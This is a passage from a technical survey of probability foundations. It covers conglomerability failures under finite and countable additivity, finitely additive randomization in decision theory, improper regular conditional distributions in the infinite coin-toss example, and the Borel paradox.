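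This is consistent, but it requires a reason to privilege the points. We could divide each point further, for instance by whether it rains tomorrow, and the old points would then be cells like the columns. The division makes no difference to a cash prize of constant value, but it matters for a prize whose value depends on the weather. The reply therefore seems to require prizes of constant value, which the third claim treats as dispensable. Uniform dominance has a similar requirement, since "better by at least ε in every state" presupposes a unit that we can compare across states.

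Peter Walley took the opposite course and made conglomerability a further requirement of rationality. Berti and colleagues explain that infinitely many acceptable transactions may not be acceptable together, but if each belongs to a different cell of a partition, only one of them will take effect. Walley's *conglomerative principle* therefore says that a transaction that is acceptable given every cell is acceptable outright. The two-row person would sell a ticket on row 1 for 0.35 given any column, so under this principle they should also sell it for 0.35 before they know the column. They refuse, because at that point they price the ticket at 1/2. Peter Williams's rival theory permits the refusal because it requires only that finite sums of acceptable transactions be acceptable.

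In *Probability and Time* (2013), Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda argued that a person's present beliefs must be conglomerable if they settle now how they will bet after each possible observation. This argument fits the case of the resold ticket well. It has less force against someone who makes no such commitments, and de Finetti's coherence condition does not require them.

Walley's requirement has some odd results when a person's buying and selling prices may differ. Berti and colleagues give an example with two opinions about the non-zero integers, partitioned into pairs of n and −n. Both opinions give the positive numbers probability 1/2, but given any pair, one gives the positive number probability 1 and the other gives the negative number probability 1. Neither opinion is conglomerable, nor is any mixture of them. Yet a person who accepts only transactions that are acceptable under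 both opinions satisfies Walley's condition, because given any pair they accept only transactions that cannot lose. The requirement is also hard to apply, because nobody has an easy general method for finding the smallest adjustment that would make a person's prices conglomerable.

### What finite additivity buys

Seidenfeld and Schervish kept finite additivity despite the conflict. With Kadane and Rafael Stern, they have since shown that it solves a problem in statistical decision theory. Statisticians compare rules for choosing an action by their *risk*, the expected loss in each state. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule has risk at least as low in every state and lower in some. Ideally the admissible rules form a *minimal complete class*, which means that every inadmissible rule is worse in this sense than some admissible one and can safely be ignored.

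*What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) begins with a case where this fails. A forecaster gives one number for an event B and another for its complement. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors, plus 1/2 for each number on the wrong side of 1/2. The only admissible forecasts are pairs (p, 1 − p).

| Forecast p | Loss if B occurs | Loss if B does not occur |
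|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Just above 1/2 | near 0.5 | near 1.5 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Just below 1/2 | near 1.5 | near 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the forecaster now chooses p at random, just above 1/2 with probability 3/4 and just below it with probability 1/4, the two risks are near 0.75 and 1.25. Their sum is slightly more than 2, and the forecaster can always reduce the excess by moving both values of p closer to 1/2. The excess never reaches 0, because at exactly 1/2 the penalties change and both risks jump to 1. Each such rule is worse than another of the same kind, so none is admissible, and some are not worse than any admissible rule. Other countably additive ways of randomizing do not help.

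Merely finitely additive randomization supplies the missing rules. Like the integer lottery, it can give probability 1 to every interval from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, however small ε is, and probability 0 to 1/2 itself. The risks are then exactly 0.5 and 1.5. The mirror-image rule below 1/2 has risks of 1.5 and 0.5, and mixtures of the two rules give the pairs of risks in between.

Seidenfeld calls this making lemonade from lemons, and gives a simpler example in which a person may choose any reward strictly between 0 and 1. No choice is best, but a finitely additive randomization that gives probability 1 to every interval (1 − ε, 1) has an expected reward of exactly 1. The drawback is that every reward it can select is less than 1, so the person's expected reward is higher than any they can receive.

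Schervish and colleagues prove that the remedy is general, assuming only that the loss has a lower bound and that all finitely additive randomizations are available. The admissible rules then form a minimal complete class, and each is a *Bayes rule*, meaning that it has the lowest average risk under some finitely additive prior probability over the states. A minimax rule, which minimizes the highest risk, also always exists, as does a least favourable prior for which every minimax rule is a Bayes rule.

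Another of their results connects this work to de Finetti's standard. If a rule has bounded risk and is not a Bayes rule for any prior, some other rule has lower risk in every state by at least a fixed positive amount. In *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, Heath and Sudderth (1978) had found that with bounded losses, the rules that are not uniformly dominated in this way are exactly the Bayes rules for finitely additive priors. The 2019 result extends this to cases where the order of averaging over data and states matters.

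But some priors have no Bayes rule. In one example, a person names an open interval inside (0, 1) and tries to make it long while missing an unknown number θ. The loss is 0.1 × (1 − length), plus 1/length if the interval contains θ. Suppose the prior gives probability 1 to every interval (0, b), however small b is. The interval (1/n, 1) then has an average risk of 0.1/n, so the person can get as close to 0 as they like, but no interval reaches it.

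No rule reaches 0, because a randomized rule would have to give probability 1 to lengths above 1 − ε for every positive ε. For any fixed θ below 1/2, such a rule is certain to pick an interval that contains θ, and the loss is then at least 1. The problem resembles Lévy's grid. For a fixed interval (x, 1), θ almost certainly lies below x, but for a fixed θ, the rule almost certainly chooses an interval that covers it. Risk is calculated by fixing θ and averaging over the rule's choices, so the person cannot use the more favourable order. Schervish and colleagues prove that a Bayes rule exists for every prior concentrated on finitely many states and, when the loss is bounded, for every countably additive prior concentrated on countably many states.

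## Infinite coin tosses, a uniform draw and countably additive probability

Countable additivity rules out the integer lottery and the two-row example, and it makes every probability conglomerable in every countable partition. But many ordinary observations divide the possibilities into uncountably many cells. An exact measurement of a length, for example, picks out one of uncountably many values, each of which usually had probability 0 beforehand. The textbook formula for conditional probability would then require dividing by 0, so countably additive theory needs another account of conditional probability.

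### Conditioning on a sigma-field

Kolmogorov supplied the standard account in 1933. It starts from a sigma-field S of events and a person who will learn, for each event in S, whether it occurred. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, compares S to an "information filter" between the person and the true state ω. A *regular conditional distribution* assigns each event B a probability P(B | S)(ω), subject to three conditions, which Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001), in *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*, set out as follows:

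1. For each state ω, P(· | S)(ω) is a countably additive probability.
2. For each event B, P(B | S)(ω) is measurable with respect to S. Roughly, it depends on ω only through what the person learns.
3. For each event A in S and each event B, ∫_A P(B | S)(ω) dP(ω) = P(A and B).

If A is the whole space, the third condition makes P(B) the average of the conditional probabilities of B, so the definition requires the averaging that fails in the two-row example. If S comes from a countable partition whose cells all have positive probability, the conditions give the textbook formula.

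They do not include the rule P(G | G) = 1, which de Finetti and Dubins imposed for every possible event G. A regular conditional distribution is *proper* at ω if it gives probability 1 to every event in S that occurs at ω, and *improper* at ω otherwise.

### A coin tossed forever

The main example in the 2001 paper comes from David Blackwell and Dubins. Someone tosses a fair coin forever. We put two sequences of results in the same group if they differ in only finitely many places. A *tail event* is one that no finite number of tosses can affect, such as "heads comes up infinitely often". Each group is a tail event, so a person who learns which tail events occurred knows which group the sequence is in.

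Any single sequence has probability 0, because its first n tosses have probability 1/2ⁿ for every n. A group contains countably many sequences, since for each n there are only finitely many ways to change the first n tosses, so by countable additivity it also has probability 0. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, every tail event has probability 0 or 1.

Now let P(B | S)(ω) be P(B) for every ω, where S is the sigma-field of tail events. The first two conditions hold because P is a countably additive probability and P(B) is constant. The integral in the third is P(A)P(B). If P(A) = 0, both this and P(A and B) are 0, and if P(A) = 1, both equal P(B). So the unconditional probability meets the definition of the conditional distribution, although it gives probability 0 to the group that contains the actual sequence. For example, if the sequence ends in an unbroken run of heads, the person learns that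 there were only finitely many tails but still gives probability 1 to infinitely many.

Changes on null events do not affect the third condition, so the person may adopt a better distribution for that group, or for any collection of groups with total probability 0. They cannot do this for a collection with positive probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that any two regular conditional distributions agree with probability 1 when a countable collection of events generates the full sigma-field on which P is defined, as it does for coin tosses.

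A 1971 argument by Dubins connects the difficulty with the integer lottery. If every group had a proper, countably additive distribution over its sequences, each group would have a most probable sequence, or a few that tie, and a fixed rule could pick one. The set V of picked sequences would have a probability because the rule is measurable. Reversing the results of the same finite set of tosses in every member of V gives another set with the same probability. There are countably many such sets, they do not overlap, and together they contain every sequence. Their equal probabilities would therefore have to add up to 1, which is impossible for the same reason that a countably additive integer lottery is.

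Theorem 3 of the 2001 paper generalizes the example. Suppose that S contains its *atoms* (the smallest events the person can learn), that P gives every event in S probability 0 or 1, and that no atom has probability 1. Then a regular conditional distribution exists and is *maximally improper*, meaning that with probability 1 it gives probability 0 to some event in S that has occurred.

A uniform draw from the numbers between 0 and 1 is another case. Let S contain every countable set of these numbers and the complement of every such set. A person who learns which events in S occurred knows the exact number drawn, but the unconditional uniform distribution again meets the three conditions and gives that number probability 0. If S instead contains all the Borel sets (the usual events on the real line), the person still learns the exact number, but the conditional distribution gives it probability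 1, except perhaps on a set of numbers that has probability 0.

The two cases differ because countably many events generate the Borel sets, while no countable collection generates the tail events. For any single event A in S, the third condition ensures that P(A | S)(ω) = 1 at almost every state in A. If countably many events generate S, the exceptions for all of those events together still have probability 0, so the distribution is proper with probability 1. For the tail events, the exceptions for each event have probability 0, but together they cover almost every sequence.

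Conditioning on the value of a real-valued measurement is safe in this sense, which limits the practical effect of impropriety. But impropriety also affects a case close to de Finetti's own work. An event is *symmetric* if reordering finitely many tosses cannot change whether it occurs. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias strictly between 0 and 1, and a person learns which symmetric events occurred. They then know the limiting frequency of heads, and hence the bias, and they know the sequence up to a reordering of finitely many tosses. The regular conditional distribution treats the tosses as independent with the correct bias, but it gives probability 0 to the set of reorderings that contains the actual sequence. Corollary 2 of the 2001 paper extends this result to any probability that ignores the order of tosses and gives probability 0 to the all-heads and all-tails sequences.

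The proof of this corollary relied on Theorem 4 and Lemma 3, which extend the analysis from single coins to mixtures of coins. Berti and Rigo pointed out that both lacked necessary conditions. *Correction Improper Regular Conditional Distributions* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2006) added these conditions and replaced the lemma's original proof, whose errors had made it "almost impossible to follow". The main additions are that S must contain its atoms and that the separate coins' conditional distributions must be jointly measurable in the sequence and the bias. Symmetric events meet the new conditions, so the corollary still holds, and Theorem 3 never depended on them.

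### Improper distributions as beliefs

Seidenfeld and colleagues argue that a distribution cannot represent coherent belief at a state where it is improper, because coherence in de Finetti's or Savage's sense requires a probability conditional on an event to assign that event probability 1. They add that conditioning on a sigma-field differs from conditioning on the events in it. A defender of the standard theory can therefore deny that P(· | S)(ω) is the person's probability given the group. This avoids the contradiction but leaves open what someone should believe once they know the group.

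The issue matters for attempts to justify standard conditioning by betting arguments. Assuming countable additivity throughout, Rescorla (2018) proved that, for someone who will learn which events in a sigma-field occurred, updating by a regular conditional distribution is the only rule that avoids a sure loss in the scenarios his theorems cover. Meehan and Zhang point out in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked* (2020) that some people who follow this rule plan to give probability 0 to whatever evidence they receive. In the coin example, such a person learns which group the sequence belongs to and then gives away a ticket that pays 1 if the sequence is in that group. They lose 1 whatever the sequence, although the ticket differs from group to group.

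Meehan and Zhang propose a revised rule, Kolmogorov–Blackwell conditionalization, which avoids the problem, and they prove a Dutch-book theorem and a converse for it. It is hard to see what a countably additive person who was going to learn all the tail events could do under such a rule, since every regular conditional distribution is improper at almost every sequence. Rescorla's later paper, *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (2025), examines the link with Dutch books without assuming that what people learn is true, so it allows for people who become certain of a falsehood.

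Under finite additivity, the coin-tosser can have a proper conditional distribution. Dubins proved in 1977 that the fair-coin probability has a finitely additive extension that is disintegrable in the partition into groups. Given a group, the person can spread their belief over its sequences as in the integer lottery, so the group as a whole has probability 1. With probability 1, the conditional probability that the first toss lands heads is still 1/2, as under the improper distribution. By the 1984 theorem, however, the extension is non-conglomerable in some countable partition. The 2001 paper leaves open whether every countably additive probability with an improper distribution of this kind has a similar extension.

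### A uniform draw and the Borel paradox

A person draws a number uniformly from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Each number x below 0.9 is paired with 0.9 + x/9, so 0.09 goes with 0.91 and 0.45 with 0.95. Every number belongs to exactly one pair. If the person considers the two members of a pair equally likely given that pair, then the event "below 0.9" has conditional probability 1/2 given every pair, although its unconditional probability is 0.9. The distribution is countably additive, yet conglomerability fails by 0.4.

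Standard theory avoids this failure by giving the lower member of each pair probability 0.9. Label each pair by its lower member, and suppose the person learns the label only to within a small margin. The possible lower numbers then fill an interval nine times as long as the possible upper numbers do. But we can also describe the pair {0.09, 0.91} as the two numbers whose distance from 1/2 is 0.41. A small margin in that distance leaves two intervals of equal length, which would give each member probability 1/2.

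| What the person learns | Numbers that fit | Probability of "below 0.9" |
|---|---|---|
| Label between 0.090 and 0.099 | 0.090 to 0.099, and 0.910 to 0.911 | 0.9 |
| Distance from 1/2 between 0.401 and 0.410 | 0.090 to 0.099, and 0.901 to 0.910 | 0.5 |

As the margins shrink to zero, both descriptions pick out the same two numbers, but the answers stay at 0.9 and 0.5. Kolmogorov called this dependence on the sigma-field the *Borel paradox*. He replied that any two sigma-fields can disagree in this way only on a set of probability 0. That is true here, because the two descriptions share only the pair {0.09, 0.91}. But if we measure distance from the midpoint of any other pair instead of from 1/2, that pair also gets 0.5. If we choose a suitable sigma-field for each pair, the disagreement extends to all of them. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had made the general point in 1986, showing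 that the paradox can affect a set of full probability when we consider enough sigma-fields together.

In the theory of de Finetti and Dubins, the pair has one conditional probability however we describe it. The person could choose 0.9 for the lower member of every pair, but the failure would then occur in another partition. Suppose they still think any two numbers below 0.9 are equally likely. By the product rule, each number from 0.9 upwards is then one-ninth as likely as any number below 0.9. We can divide the numbers into cells of ten, spaced 0.1 apart, such as 0.04, 0.14, and so on up to 0.94. Each cell has one member at or above 0.9, so the conditional probability of "0.9 or above" is (1/9)/(9 + 1/9) = 1/82 given any cell. Its unconditional probability is 1/10.

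*Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* shows more generally that such failures are unavoidable under certain assumptions. Let κ be an uncountable size, and suppose κ null events can together make up an event of positive probability, as the single points do in a uniform draw. Then conglomerability fails in some partition with at most κ cells. The theorem uses Dubins's conditional probabilities and assumes there are enough measurable sets. It also assumes κ is not weakly inaccessible, which excludes certain infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist.

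The assumption about measurable sets is necessary. Suppose the only events are countable sets of numbers, which have probability 0, and their complements, which have probability 1. Uncountably many null points make up the whole space, but conglomerability holds in every partition into such events. If one cell has probability 1, conditioning on it leaves the probability of every event unchanged. Otherwise all the cells are countable, so there are uncountably many of them. Any countable event is then disjoint from some cell, and given that cell, the event has probability 0 and its complement has probability 1.

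### Stopping at countable additivity

One argument for countable additivity is that rational beliefs should be conglomerable in every countable partition. The uniform draw suggests that this argument proves too much, because requiring conglomerability in uncountable partitions as well, with Dubins's conditional probabilities, rules out the uniform distribution. In sufficiently rich spaces, this requirement leaves only *completely additive* probabilities, which put all their weight on countably many points. Regular conditional distributions would avoid this, but Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, object that these exist only for countably additive probabilities. Using them to argue against finite additivity therefore begs the question.

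In *Why Countable Additivity?* (2013), Easwaran gives two reasons to stop at countable additivity that do not depend on conglomerability. The first, taken from Brian Skyrms, is a Dutch book made only of bets that the person strictly prefers to accept. In the integer lottery, the person values each ticket at 0, so they would gladly sell ticket i for 1/3ⁱ. Selling all the tickets brings in 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2, but the person must pay out 1. With a uniform draw, an opponent would have to pay a positive amount for each of uncountably many tickets. Those payments add up to infinity, so the person is safe.

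Seidenfeld and colleagues see no reason why someone must accept infinitely many favourable bets but not infinitely many fair ones. Easwaran's reason is that giving away a ticket exposes the person to a possible loss with no possible gain. The second objection from Seidenfeld and colleagues is more damaging, because it uses called-off bets. A person who considers the members of each pair equally likely will gladly pay 0.89 for a ticket on "below 0.9" and, for every pair, sell a called-off ticket on the same event at 0.51. Only one called-off bet takes effect, so the opponent pays only one premium, and the person loses 0.38 whatever the number. A supporter of the standard theory can still reject the price of 1/2 given a pair, but only by making the price depend on how we describe the pair.

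Easwaran's second reason is the *Comparative Principle* that no partition can have every cell strictly more likely under one probability function than under another. Every ticket-holder in the integer lottery would be better off in a lottery that counts coin tosses until the first head, where ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ, although each lottery has exactly one winner. This conflict between numerical probabilities cannot arise on an uncountable partition, because no probability can be positive on uncountably many cells. The principle is attractive, but the advantage of 1/2ⁿ has no positive lower bound, and someone who accepts indifference between 0 and a loss of 1/n in state n has already rejected similar dominance reasoning.

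The principle also becomes more restrictive if one event can be more likely than another without having a higher probability. Easwaran wants to allow this, so that a possible event of probability 0 can be more likely than an impossible one. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the principle then excludes the uniform distribution. The example combines a coin toss with a uniform draw from the numbers above 0 and up to 1. The outcomes are partitioned into cells, one for each number y in that range, containing "heads and y", "tails and y/2" and "tails and y/2 + 1/2". Given heads, each cell contains one possible outcome, and given tails it contains two. These outcomes all have probability 0 and are equally likely, but two together are more likely than one. Every cell is therefore more likely given tails than given heads, which the principle forbids.

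They also give another argument that countable additivity leads to complete additivity if enough sets have probabilities. In 1930, Stanisław Ulam showed how to arrange subsets of a space of the smallest uncountable size in a table with uncountably many rows and countably many columns. Sets in the same column do not overlap, and the sets in each row together cover all but countably many points. If every point has probability 0, countable additivity requires each row to contain a set of positive probability. Some column must then contain uncountably many of these sets, which is impossible because their probabilities would add up to more than 1. So a countably additive probability defined on all the table's sets cannot give every point probability 0.

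This objection is less persuasive to someone content to leave some sets without a probability. Bingham takes that position when he reviews six reasons for finite additivity that Seidenfeld gives in *Remarks on the theory of conditional probability* (2000). He thinks giving every subset of the unit square a probability is no more desirable than giving every subset an area. He does not dispute that finitely additive strategies solve some games that have no countably additive solution, or that Bayesian statisticians often use finitely additive priors.

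Another of the six reasons is that limiting frequencies need not be countably additive. If each of infinitely many outcomes occurs only finitely often, each has limiting frequency 0. Bingham answers that if the repetitions are independent, such a sequence has probability 0 by the strong law of large numbers. But his calculation assumes that the outcome probabilities add up to 1, so it shows that countable additivity is consistent with frequencies, not that frequencies require it.

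Seidenfeld's sixth and longest reason concerns conditioning on null events. Bingham concentrates on cases in which no regular conditional distribution exists. The usual example adds a set without a length to the Borel sets between 0 and 1, and then conditions on the Borel sets. This conditioning reveals the exact number, so a regular conditional distribution would have to give each event 1 or 0 according to whether it contains that number. Every event would then differ from some Borel set by only a null event, but the added set does not. Bingham considers this space contrived and says that probabilists seldom need regular conditional distributions. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of existence, but it does not address the coin example, which uses the ordinary space of coin tosses and in which the distribution exists but is improper.
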